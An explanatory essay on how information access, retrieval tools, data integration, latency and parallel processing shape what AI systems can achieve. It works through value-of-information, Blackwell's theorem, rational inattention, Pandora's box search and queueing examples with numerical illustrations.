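# How access to information and data integration affect what AI systems can do

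## What effective capability means and how AI systems get information

AI systems built on the same trained model can differ widely in what they achieve because they differ in what information they can reach, what it costs and how quickly it arrives. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 830 hard research questions to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. It answered 14.58% correctly with a weak search tool and 93.49% when the researchers gave it the evidence.

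*Model capability* is what a trained model can do with the information in its weights (the numbers set during training) and its prompt (the text it receives with a request). *Effective capability* is what the whole system achieves on a task, given its model, information sources, tools, budget and time. The 93.49% nearly measures GPT-4.1's model capability on these questions, because the prompt held all the evidence needed, a setup called an *oracle condition*. The 14.58% measures the effective capability of GPT-4.1 with one particular search tool, and a different tool would give a different figure.

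Writers on AI policy have had trouble drawing a similar line between models and systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. GPT-5 is a model in this sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives ChatGPT as an example of a system, because it combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. Sun and colleagues also recount a dispute over Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, which argued that its algorithm and its database of numerical descriptions of faces were separate components. Whether or not that argument holds legally, the ability to identify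 a stranger depends on both, because the algorithm needs a collection of known faces to search.

Some definitions of capability already take inputs and conditions into account. The glossary of *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real use, defines a model's capabilities as what it can reliably do "given specified inputs and conditions". Under this definition, a capability score is incomplete unless its inputs and conditions are reported with it.

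Information is only part of what a system adds to a model. Developers call the software around a model its scaffolding, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of an external calculator that helps a system with arithmetic. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolding raised the average score of a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, from 0.488 to 0.750, and that of a stronger one, Gemini-3.5-flash, from 0.761 to 0.871. The paper attributes the gains mainly to skills that the models already had but used unreliably, such as keeping to an answer format, so new information may account for little of the improvement. The stronger model gained fewer points, but each model closed roughly half of the gap between its original score and a perfect score of 1.

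*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared scaffolds on a set of test questions for AI assistants and found that changing the scaffold changed a single model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model tested gained the most from structured scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. An experiment therefore has to hold both the model and the scaffold fixed to isolate the effect of information access.

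### Routes by which information reaches a model

AI models first get information through training. During pre-training, a model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio over weeks or months, and its weights retain part of what those examples contain. This information is broad, and the model can use it without searching. But it stops at the date when the developers collected their data, and it omits whatever they could not collect, such as a company's private records. Repeating pre-training is expensive, so developers keep systems current partly by connecting models to outside databases of recent facts, a practice that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

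Most information that a model did not learn in training has to reach it through the prompt. A user can paste in a contract, or a program can add text automatically. The prompt must fit within the *context window*, the amount of text, counted in tokens (word pieces), that a model can take in at once. A company with ten million documents cannot fit them all, so a person or program has to select which ones to include.

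A *retriever* is a program that selects documents from a collection in answer to a query. Keyword retrievers such as BM25, the weak tool in the GPT-4.1 result, rank documents by the words they share with the query. Newer retrievers convert queries and documents into lists of numbers and pick the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's, so a search for cars can find a page that mentions only automobiles.

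Querying a database requires more precision. The system writes a formal request, say for all March invoices above €10,000, and gets back the matching rows. To write it, the system must know which table holds the invoices and whether the amounts include tax. This knowledge can come from a *semantic layer*, which is a machine-readable description of what the tables, fields and measures in a set of databases mean.

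Web search is also a form of retrieval, but the system's operator does not control the collection being searched. Although it covers far more than any private archive, the pages and their ranking change over time, which is one reason Chen and colleagues give for testing agents on a fixed set of documents.

Sensors and devices supply a continuous stream of data. An *event* is a new record that may call for a response, such as a sensor reading, a message or a card payment. Automated systems in factories and financial markets ran on such streams long before language models existed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has begun to connect language models to devices through its Model Hardware Standard, which it offered to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026. The standard gives a device simple commands such as "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the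 temperature), which an agent can use without custom software for each instrument.

### One request through the agent loop

An *agent* is a model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing the next action. Suppose a maintenance manager asks an agent whether a pump that failed this morning is still under warranty. The model receives the question and descriptions of the tools it can use, in this case a search engine for the company's documents and an equipment database. It writes a query, perhaps "warranty pump P-114". The model only produces text, so the program around it has to recognise the text as a request, pass it to the search engine and return the result to the model. Each such request is a *tool call*.

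The retriever ranks the documents and returns the top few, often shortened to save tokens. Chen and colleagues, for instance, returned five results per search and kept only the first 512 tokens of each. In the pump case, one extract from the purchase contract contains the warranty clause, which covers the pump for 24 months from the day it entered service. If the clause had been on page nine, beyond the cutoff, the model would have needed another tool to open the whole document. The contract does not give that date, so the model sends a second query, to the equipment database, and gets a date 20 months in the past. It can now answer that the warranty has about four months left.

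If the first search had missed the contract, the model might have tried other search terms. It might also have relied on its training to assume a typical twelve-month warranty and told the manager that the cover had run out. Each extra pass through the loop gives the model another chance to find missing information, but it also adds tokens for the operator to pay for and makes the manager wait longer.

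A *connector* is the software that carries tool calls to a particular source. In 2024, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, each new source required its own custom connector. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces these with one open standard. The owner of a source runs a "server" that exposes data or tools, and any compatible AI application can connect to it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's directory listed more than 950 such servers by July 2026, though this figure doesn't show how many of them any one system uses.

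### Access and integration

*Information access* means which sources a system can reach, at what cost and with what delay. Coverage is the share of relevant records the system can reach. In the pump example, coverage falls short if the contract exists only as a paper copy in a filing cabinet. Accuracy is how well the records match the facts; someone may have mistyped the date the pump entered service. Freshness is how closely a record reflects the current state of what it describes. Last night's copy of the equipment database will not show that a technician swapped the pump at dawn. Monetary cost includes fees for searches and data, and for the tokens the model reads and writes. *Latency* is the time from an event or a request to the response.

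Improving one of these properties can worsen another. A stored copy of a record is quicker and cheaper to consult than the original, but it can become outdated. In the version of the standard that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released in July, servers now attach a lifetime in milliseconds to some responses, which tells an application how long it may reuse its copy. Whether a fresher or fuller source is worth its price and delay depends on the *value of information*, which is how much seeing a piece of information before deciding is expected to improve the decision.

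A system can have good access to every source and still fail because the sources aren't connected. *Data integration* is the work of connecting separate sources so that a system can find, match and interpret records about the same thing together. For example, a retailer might keep invoices in one database, where Maria Silva is customer 40718, and complaints in another, where she appears only under an email address. A user asks an agent with access to both databases whether anyone who complained this month also has an overdue invoice. The agent finds Maria's complaint, searches the invoices for her email address, finds nothing and answers no, although she has owed money since spring. Both queries ran without an error, which makes this kind of failure harder to notice than a failed connection.

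A table that links the two identifiers would solve the matching problem. Without one, the agent could try to match customers by name and postal address, but this would take more tool calls and produce some false matches. The agent also has to interpret the matched records correctly. If the billing department counts an invoice as overdue after 30 days and the sales department after 60, the agent can match the records perfectly and still give a wrong answer. A semantic layer helps by recording which rule applies.

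Laboratories have the same problem with their instruments. According to Anthropic, each instrument has its own programming interface, and even connected instruments have no common way to share data with an agent. Anthropic's hardware standard includes plain-language tags in which users record what the software does not reveal, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses these tags to produce a file describing what the device can measure and which safety limits apply. Anthropic, which developed the standard, estimates that it cuts integration work from weeks or months to hours or minutes.

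Some information is hard to access and integrate because nobody has written it down. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) compare two jobs a company might give Claude. To restructure part of a large program, Claude needs to read the code, which is usually in one central repository. To develop a sales strategy for an important client, it needs the customer records and also the unwritten knowledge of account executives, marketers and outside contacts. Appel and colleagues argue that, all else equal, a lack of such context makes Claude "less capable". This is a loss of effective capability, since the model's weights are the same for both jobs.

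### Latency and throughput

A system's speed can be measured by its latency, the time one event or request waits for a response, or by its *throughput*, the number of events or requests it handles per unit of time. Suppose a bank's fraud check takes two seconds per card payment. One server checking payments one at a time handles 30 a minute and ten servers handle 300, but each check still takes two seconds. If the shop's terminal approves the payment after one second, the result arrives too late, no matter how many servers the bank adds.

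The two measures affect each other once a system is overloaded. If 400 payments a minute arrive at servers that can check 300, the backlog grows by 100 every minute and each new payment waits longer than the one before. Adding servers shortens the wait, but not below the two seconds that the check itself takes. The July 2026 version of MCP helps with this sort of load. Each request now carries everything a server needs to process it, so an operator can run many copies of a server and send any request to any copy. Extra copies do little to speed up a single search on an idle server.

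Latency accumulates when an agent makes a series of tool calls, each depending on the previous answer. Ten such calls of two seconds each take 20 seconds, plus the model's own processing time. Some devices need a response sooner than an agent can work one out, so the Model Hardware Standard lets the agent write a script in advance. In Anthropic's tests, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and observed the beam through a camera, then used what it had learned to write a program that aligned the laser in a single command, with no reasoning between steps.

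### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on how information changes effective capability comes from six kinds of source, which support different conclusions. Theory derives what must follow from stated assumptions. For example, extra servers cannot shorten a chain of steps in which each needs the result of the last, but it takes observation to learn how often real tasks have that form. A controlled experiment can attribute a difference in results to information if the experimenter changes the information and keeps the model and the scaffold fixed. Its results may not carry over to ordinary work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness. Field measurement observes systems in ordinary work, but an organisation that installs new sensors often changes its staffing or procedures at the same time, and nobody can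 separate the effects without a good comparison group. Usage records show behaviour on a larger scale than any experiment. Appel and colleagues, for example, sampled one million exchanges between Claude and the software of business customers. Such records contain what customers sent and what came back, but usually don't show whether the answer was right. Surveys cover firms that leave no such records, but the answers are only as detailed as the questions. The US Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in producing goods or services in the last two weeks, but not what data the AI could reach. Company accounts often give the most detail about how a system connects to its sources, and they can establish that an arrangement worked at least once. They are poor evidence of how often it works, because the company chose which cases to publish.

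## What information is worth, and how cost and delay reduce it

Information has value for a decision only if it could change the decision. A manager who will scrap a machine whether or not it works gains nothing from testing it. The usual method of calculating this value goes back to Ronald Howard's paper *Information Value Theory* (1966).

Let X be the unknown state of the world (say, whether a machine is faulty), a an action, and u(a, X) the payoff from taking that action in that state. Without further information, the best a person can do is choose the action with the highest expected payoff, maxₐ E[u(a, X)], where E stands for an average weighted by probability. If a signal S arrives first, the person can choose a different action for each signal. The value of information is the difference:

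VOI(S) = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, X) | S] ] − maxₐ E[u(a, X)]

The inner expectation uses the probabilities as revised after seeing S, and the outer one averages over the signals that might arrive. For a signal that reveals the state exactly, the formula becomes the *expected value of perfect information*:

EVPI = E[ maxₐ u(a, X) ] − maxₐ E[u(a, X)]

No source can be worth more than the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), so a search that costs more than the EVPI isn't worth starting. Neither the EVPI nor the value of information (VOI) can fall below zero, because a person can ignore a useless signal. When payoffs are in money and the person is indifferent to risk, a signal's VOI is also the highest price worth paying for it.

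### A machine that may be faulty

Suppose a machine is faulty with probability 0.2. An ignored fault costs $1,000, and a repair costs $300 whether or not the machine is faulty. On average, a manager loses $200 by ignoring the machine and $300 by repairing it, so a manager without information should leave it alone. With perfect information, the manager would repair the machine only when it was faulty.

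Real sensors make mistakes. Suppose a sensor raises an alarm for 90% of faulty machines (its sensitivity) and raises none for 90% of working ones (its specificity). It raises an alarm with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the probability of a fault after an alarm is 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%. A repair is worth its cost when that probability is above 30%, so the manager repairs after every alarm. When there is no alarm, the probability of a fault is 0.02 / 0.74, less than 3%, and the manager does nothing. The sensor misses a fault in 2% of all cases.

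Now suppose whoever reads the sensor mistakes 10% of its signals for their opposite. When there is a fault, the reader perceives an alarm with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and specificity falls to 82% by the same calculation. The manager repairs in 0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 30.8% of cases and misses a fault in 0.2 × 0.18 = 3.6%.

Delay can make a repair useless even when the sensor is read correctly. Suppose half of the faults cause their loss before the reading arrives. The manager can't tell which ones, so still pays $300 for every alarm acted on. The sensor detects a fault in 18% of cases, so the repair comes too late in 9% of all cases.

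| What the manager has | Expected cost of repairs | Expected loss from faults | Total | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | $0 | 0.20 × $1,000 = $200 | $200 | – |
| Perfect information | 0.20 × $300 = $60 | $0 | $60 | $140 |
| Sensor, read correctly | 0.26 × $300 = $78 | 0.02 × $1,000 = $20 | $98 | $102 |
| Sensor, 10% of signals misread | 0.308 × $300 = $92.40 | 0.036 × $1,000 = $36 | $128.40 | $71.60 |
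| Sensor read correctly, half of faults strike first | 0.26 × $300 = $78 | (0.02 + 0.09) × $1,000 = $110 | $188 | $12 |

Misreading removes about $30 of the sensor's value. Delay removes $90, although the late readings are just as accurate as the prompt ones. Once about 57% of faults happen before the reading arrives, the sensor is worth nothing, because a repair after an alarm then costs more than it saves. Because the two defects add up, the manager should also ignore the sensor if the reader misreads 10% of signals and half of the faults happen before the reading arrives. A $300 repair after an alarm then prevents only $266 of expected damage. Any fee is subtracted from the sensor's value, so at $15 a reading the prompt sensor is still well worth consulting, but the late one isn't.

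The value of a source depends on which other sources the manager has. Suppose the manager buys a second sensor of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first's. When both raise an alarm, the manager repairs. When they disagree, their evidence cancels out, so the probability of a fault returns to 20% and the manager does nothing. The expected loss falls from $98 to $89, so the second sensor is worth $9 to someone who already has the first. Other sources are worth more together than apart, and much of the value of data integration comes from combining them. In the pump example, either the contract or the equipment database alone might have left the manager's decision unchanged.

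### Better sources and better readers

Economists call the misread sensor a *garbling* of the accurate one, meaning that it is the same signal with noise added afterwards. To define this exactly, write σ(s | x) for the probability that a source σ produces signal s when the state is x. A second source τ is a garbling of σ if there are probabilities γ(t | s), which do not depend on the state, such that

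τ(t | x) = Σₛ γ(t | s) σ(s | x)

In the machine example σ is the sensor, γ is the careless reader, and τ is what the manager ends up with. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that garbling is the only thing that makes one source worse than another for every purpose. If V(σ) is the highest expected payoff a person can reach using σ, then

V(σ) ≥ V(τ) for all prior probabilities, actions and payoffs, if and only if τ is a garbling of σ

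The easy half of the theorem is that the accurate sensor can't be worse than the noisy one, since anyone who has it could add the noise themselves and do exactly as well. The more surprising half is that if τ is *not* a garbling of σ, then τ is the better source for some decision.

Most pairs of sources are of this second kind, and the theorem doesn't rank them. Suppose sensor A catches every fault but raises a false alarm for 30% of sound machines, while sensor B never raises a false alarm but misses 30% of faults. With the costs above, A is worth $68 and B is worth $98. If an ignored fault cost $10,000 instead, the manager without information would repair every machine, for $300. Sensor A would then save $168 by clearing some machines, but B would be worth nothing, because the risk of a missed fault would still lead the manager to repair every machine. Similarly, whether a retriever that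 misses few relevant documents is better than one that returns few irrelevant ones can depend on how much harm each kind of error does, so a ranking from one set of test questions may not hold for another task.

A model can also add noise by misreading a source, and the software between them can lose information before the model sees it. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, for example, the search tool passes on only the opening of each document. The system can recover the missing information only by going back for the rest of the document or by drawing on another source, such as the model's training.

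This helps explain why a source and the model that reads it are *complements*, meaning that an improvement in one makes an improvement in the other more valuable. For a sensor with accuracy a (its sensitivity and specificity being equal) and a reader who misreads a share e of signals, the accuracy q that reaches the manager satisfies

q − ½ = (a − ½)(1 − 2e)

Eliminating reading errors is worth more when the sensor is more accurate. In the machine example, the information is worth 380q − 240 dollars, or nothing if that is negative, where q is the accuracy of the signal as read. Eliminating reading errors is worth about $30 with a 90% accurate sensor, but only about $15 with a 70% accurate one, because its signal contains less information. Below an accuracy of about 63%, a signal never changes what the manager should do, so small improvements to a very poor source may have no effect.

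Blackwell's theorem guarantees only that misreading a source cannot make it more useful. It doesn't imply that sources and models are always complements, because information a model learned in training can replace a source. For example, a model that learned the boiling point of ethanol in training gains nothing from looking it up, however well it reads.

The theorem also assumes that processing is free and that the person uses signals correctly. The claim that information can never hurt depends on the second assumption. Suppose a sensor is only 55% accurate and the manager repairs after every alarm anyway. The expected loss rises from $200 to $231, whereas a manager who understood the sensor would have ignored it. A language model that believes a false web page makes the same mistake of trusting an unreliable source.

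### When processing is the bottleneck

The other assumption, that processing information takes no time or effort, fails for anyone with more to read than time to read it. Sims (2006) observes in *Rational Inattention* that people come across far more economically relevant information than they act on. He models a person as a communication channel with a limited capacity, measured in bits, the unit also used for internet connections.

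The limit is on how much a person's actions can depend on the state of the world. Entropy measures uncertainty about that state in bits. If a machine is faulty with probability 0.2, the uncertainty about its condition is 0.72 bits, and the 90% sensor removes 0.36 of them on average. This average reduction is called mutual information, written I(X; a) when it links the state to the action. A *rationally inattentive* person chooses actions to maximise E[u(a, X)] subject to I(X; a) ≤ κ, where κ is the capacity. That capacity has to cover everything in the person's life, so they use it on whatever affects the payoff most and know the rest only roughly. In *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), Sims showed that such a limit can play much the same role in a model as a cost of adjusting behaviour, so a slow reaction to news doesn't prove that the news arrived late.

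The capacity limit is separate from the cost of access. Sims calls subscriptions, telephone lines and internet connections "wiring", and points out that a faster cable does not replace the work of turning prices and incomes into a decision. The cost of investigation is separate from both, and arises when information doesn't exist until someone pays to produce it. His example is the head of a drug company who might approve a clinical trial or a focus group on packaging, or step outside to see if it is raining. If the two possible answers to each question are equally likely beforehand, each answer yields exactly one bit, even though the clinical trial costs far more than the other two.

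Sims was writing about people, but the distinction also applies to AI systems. GPT-4.1 missed a few of the *BrowseComp-Plus* questions even in the oracle condition. Some of those questions may have been faulty, but a better search tool would not have helped with the rest.

A more informative source can lead to worse decisions when attention or further evidence is costly. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which a clinician can order tests after hearing from an AI system. Treatment is worth 3 for a severe case (probability 0.1), 1 for a mild case (0.3) and −3 for the remaining patients (0.6), whom it harms. Without the AI system, the clinician finds testing worthwhile, since her treatment decisions are worth 0.364 on average and the tests cost her 0.244.

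Now the AI system identifies every severe case without error, and the clinician treats those patients at once. Testing the others could help only the mild cases, whose smaller benefit doesn't justify the cost, so she stops testing and treats none of them. The value of her decisions falls by 17.6%, to 0.300. She is better off because she saves the cost of the tests, but patients with mild cases lose the benefit of treatment.

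This doesn't contradict Blackwell, because the clinician's further evidence isn't free. Chen, Lin and Huang also prove that, for the family of costs they study, the harm can't arise when there are only two states, so it can't affect the manager with one machine. Where it can arise, the advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first makes decisions worse and then makes them better, as the advice becomes good enough to replace the tests it discouraged. These results assume ideally rational people, and finding out how often real clinicians cut back on tests for this reason would take observation. But they give a reason to record what people (or agents) stop checking after an AI system advises them, as well as what they decide.

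### Which source to open first

An agent with several sources has to decide which to consult first and when to stop. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) is the classic treatment of this problem. A searcher, Pandora, faces a set of closed boxes, each of which contains an unknown reward X and costs c to open. She opens them one at a time, may stop whenever she likes, and keeps only the best reward she has found.

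Trying out every possible sequence soon becomes unmanageable, but Weitzman proved that Pandora needs only one number for each box. This is its reservation value z (he calls it a reservation price), which solves

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the value of the information from opening the box, for someone who already has a reward of z. So z is the reward at which Pandora would be indifferent between stopping and opening only this box. She should open the box with the highest z, and stop when her best reward so far exceeds the z of every box still closed.

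Suppose one source pays 100 with probability 0.5 and costs 10 to consult. Let z be the payoff already in hand at which consulting the source would just break even. Then 10 = 0.5 × (100 − z), which gives z = 80. Another source pays 200 with probability 0.1 and costs 5, so 5 = 0.1 × (200 − z) and z = 150. The agent should consult the second source first because its z is higher, even though the first has the higher expected gain after costs, 40 against 15. That order yields 51 on average, and the reverse order yields 50.

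This is because an agent who starts with the safer source will always open the riskier one too, since even a reward of 100 is below 150. An agent who starts with the riskier source has a one in ten chance of finding 200 and saving the cost of opening the other. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, gives the same explanation for a similar pair of boxes. Only the upper part of a source's distribution affects its place in the order. Whether a disappointing result would be worth 0 or 50 doesn't change z, because the agent wouldn't stop at either.

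The rule is simpler when all the sources might contain the same thing. If an agent is looking for one document worth R, and a source that costs c to search has it with probability p, then z = R − c/p, and the agent should start with the source that has the highest probability of success per dollar. It should try a free-text search with a 30% chance of finding the document for one cent before a licensed database with a 60% chance for ten cents, even though the database is more likely to have the document.

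Weitzman includes delay as well as cost. If a reward arrives late enough that it is worth only a fraction β of its size today, the equation becomes

c = βE[max(X − z, 0)] − (1 − β)z

The second term is there because waiting for a new result also delays the reward already in hand. In his example, a firm can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha looks better on every ordinary measure, but its reservation value is about 56 and omega's is about 58, so the firm should try omega first. If omega took three periods, its reservation value would drop to about 40 and the firm should try alpha first.

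The rule depends on the rewards being *independent*, so that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. Documents often violate this condition. If two news sites copied the same agency report, reading the first makes the second nearly worthless, and if three searches of an archive find nothing, the file probably isn't there. Weitzman lists other conditions, including known costs and no binding deadline, and warns that the rule "does not readily generalize". The model doesn't cover opening several boxes at once, and it doesn't cover cases where two documents must be combined, because Pandora's payoff comes from a single box.

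Later economists have relaxed some of these conditions. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, found that a rule based on reservation prices remains optimal for a large class of ways in which a searcher might learn about the sources while searching. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, allowed the searcher to take a box without looking inside. This saves the cost of inspection but risks taking a box worth less than expected, and it can change the order of search and when to stop. A model does something similar when it answers from its training without opening the document that would confirm the answer. Researchers test whether real agents stop near the right point by charging them for each piece of evidence.

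### Private gain and social gain

The discussion so far has covered the value of information to one decision-maker. Hirshleifer (1971) showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that information can make one person much richer without making society any richer.

He imagines a community in which everyone owns 100 units of corn now and will own 200 units next season in a good state of the world (probability 0.6) or 80 in a bad one (0.4). People can trade claims on future corn. A claim to one unit in the good state costs 0.3 units of present corn, and a claim to one unit in the bad state costs 0.5. Suppose one person secretly learns that the good state is coming. That person sells claims to 80 units in the bad state, knowing they are worthless, for 40 units of present corn, and uses that corn to buy claims to another 133 units in the good state, leaving the trading partners with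 133 fewer units next season.

If everybody learned the same news before trading, nobody would buy the worthless claims. Prices would change, but each person would still end up with the 200 units they would have had anyway. Hirshleifer concludes that the community as a whole should pay nothing for the news.

The news gains social value once people can use it to produce more. In a second version of the example, each person can give up one unit of present corn to grow an extra 2.5 units in one of the two states. At the starting prices, they all choose the bad state. If everyone hears that the good state is coming, they all switch to it, and each has 2.5 units more than they would have had. But someone who is the only one to hear the news gains 137.5 units, nearly all of it from other people, so the private reward for hearing it before everyone else is still far larger than the benefit to the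 community.

Hirshleifer calls this kind of information *foreknowledge*. Everyone will learn it in time, as with tomorrow's weather, so the only advantage is in knowing early. He contrasts it with *discovery*, which uncovers something that would otherwise stay hidden, such as the properties of a new alloy. Economists had argued that inventors do too little research because others copy their results. Hirshleifer points out that inventors can also speculate on the price changes their inventions will cause, and concludes that theory alone can't determine whether people spend too much or too little on finding things out.

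How much the owner of an automated system gains from a faster response can be a poor guide to how much society gains. A sensor that warns of a breakdown before it happens saves a machine, but a trading system that reacts to public news a fraction of a second before its rivals may mostly take money from them. Measurements of trading races should therefore be interpreted differently from measurements of early warnings.

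### Knowledge that stays local

In the faulty-machine example, the manager could buy a sensor, but much useful knowledge is not captured by any sensor or database. Friedrich Hayek made this point central to his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which attacked the idea that a planning board could run an economy if it had enough data. He argued that the data are never all available to one mind, because much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shopkeeper knows which customers will wait for a delivery, and a shipper knows which lorry is about to return half empty. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the people who have such knowledge.

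Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that advanced AI weakens this case in two ways. It turns more local knowledge into records that can be shared, as when a retailer's sales data show what a shopkeeper used to know from experience. It also lets headquarters process more of those records before each decision. Their argument concerns systems that can do all human cognitive work, which is much more than today's retrieval agents can do.

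Their model has a headquarters and N local managers, each with an asset such as a café. When local knowledge can't move, headquarters gains nothing by owning the café, because the café is no use without the manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood. The manager, meanwhile, loses part of the incentive to acquire that knowledge. Local ownership is then better, as Hayek thought. When the knowledge can move, central ownership is better if

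λ > (N / K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which effort becomes more productive when headquarters coordinates the assets, α is the share of a manager's contribution that he could realise alone, and K is the number of assets headquarters can process. With ten cafés and α = 0.2, the condition requires coordination to multiply productivity by about 2.5 if headquarters can process five cafés, and by about 1.24 if it can process all ten. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it assumes that the managers are alike.

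Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence mainly from retail. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. These cases show that decision-making can move to headquarters once information becomes easy to send there. They are weaker evidence about AI, because both began decades before language models and relied on sales figures that tills record anyway.

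Daron Acemoglu (2023) takes Hayek's side in a column also published in Khaleej Times as *Would AI-enabled communism work?* He quotes Hayek's remark that such knowledge "cannot enter into statistics" and infers that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with it. The dispute is partly about how much of what people know is tacit by nature and how much hasn't been recorded yet. In Appel and colleagues' sales example, the account executives' unwritten knowledge could be either kind. A company could record their calls but might still miss what they notice and never mention.

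Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, agrees that AI can move knowledge but doubts that all of it will move to the centre. A franchise's headquarters has tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while much of what its local managers do is already in the operating manual. If AI makes the headquarters' knowledge available to everyone, a restaurant owner could forecast demand without belonging to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model allows for this reversal, though they expect the centre to keep its advantage where local decisions depend heavily on one another. Which way the knowledge moves will depend on who can get capable AI and who controls the records, neither of which the model determines.

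Delay would keep some decisions local even if AI made all of them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of rovers on Mars, which have to act on their own because signals from Earth take minutes to reach them.

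## What parallel processing of events can and cannot speed up

A person can follow only a few things at a time, but an operator can run as many copies of a trained model as the hardware allows. A company could assign one copy to each of its databases, sensors and devices, and the copies would watch them all at once. This raises effective capability mainly when each copy can do its work without knowing what the others have seen.

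The best-known version of this argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster, and a collective superintelligence is many smaller minds interacting. Bostrom thinks speed suits long chains of steps that must be done in order, while the collective form suits tasks that divide into parts. The collective form improves when it gains members or organises them better. Watching thousands of sensors seems to suit the collective form.

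*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, so even if it took a thousand switches to do the work of one firing, a machine could think 10,000 times faster. This is a claim about what is physically possible, and its only connection to today's agents is that they run on the same transistors.

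The reading-group guide gives an example of how working faster differs from working in parallel. A person who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one, because each has to do the whole search. The guide's conclusion is that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. One objection it covers is that people in a group have different knowledge and approaches. Its reply is that a fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

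### Ten thousand sensors

Suppose a company has 10,000 sensors and each sends an event every 10 seconds, so that 1,000 events arrive per second. The number of copies needed to keep up follows from a theorem that Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, write as

L = λW

Here λ is the average number of items that arrive per unit of time, W is the average time an item spends in the system, and L is the average number of items in the system. If 1,000 events arrive per second, a model takes 2 seconds per event, and no event has to wait, then an average of 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 copies are at work. If people did the work and took 30 seconds per event, 30,000 of them would have to be working at any moment. The company would need about 126,000 employees working 40-hour weeks to cover nights and weekends as well.

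The law holds regardless of the order in which the system handles items or how much handling times vary, as long as the averages are stable. It gives only averages, however. Little and Graves use it to calculate that a maternity ward with five births a day and an average stay of 2.5 days holds 12.5 mothers on average, but warn that the hospital would need more than 13 beds. Similarly, 2,000 copies would be too few about half the time. If events arrive independently and at random, the number in progress has a standard deviation of about 45, so 2,150 copies would almost always be enough.

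But real events often arrive together. After a power cut, every sensor might send an extra event at the same moment, adding 10,000 events at once. A system with 2,200 copies can process 1,100 events a second, but 1,000 normally arrive each second, so it would take 100 seconds to clear the extra events.

At 500 tokens per event and an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the model costs $0.0005 per event, or $43,200 a day for the sensors' 86.4 million events. People paid $20 an hour would cost about 17 cents per event, or $14.4 million a day. The model is far cheaper, but if only one event in a million matters, the company spends $500 to find each of the roughly 86 that matter each day. The system is worth paying for only if finding one is worth more than that.

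The model can monitor every sensor at once, but the people who respond to its alarms still can't, and false alarms add to their work. If the model raises an alarm for 0.1% of ordinary events, it produces about 86,400 false alarms a day. Checking each for 30 seconds would occupy 30 people around the clock, and only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

### Filtering events before the model reads them

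Most monitoring systems would send only some events to a large model. A cheap filter, such as a rule that passes only unusual readings, can remove most events first. Engineers call a series of such stages a cascade. If the filter passes 1% of events, the large model needs only 20 copies on average and costs $432 a day, plus the cost of running the filter.

But the system then misses everything the filter misses. If the filter passes 90% of the events that matter, it discards almost nine of them a day, and a better large model can't recover them. If an event must pass every stage of a cascade, the share of important events that survives is the product of the shares each stage passes, so two stages that each pass 90% of the important events they receive leave 81%.

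Each day, the filter in the example saves $42,768 but misses 8.64 important events, or about $4,950 saved for each event missed (ignoring the cost of the filter itself and assuming the large model recognises every important event it reads). The company should use the filter if missing an important event costs it less than that, and otherwise have the large model read everything. The filter also makes it worthwhile to monitor for much smaller problems, because finding an important event costs about $6 instead of $500.

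The operator may not know how much the filter misses. The operator can find out by sending the large model a random sample of the discarded events. A 0.1% sample would cost only about $43 a day, but so few of the 85.5 million discarded events are important that the sample would contain one about every 116 days. Planting artificial faults tests the filter more quickly, but only for faults that somebody has thought of.

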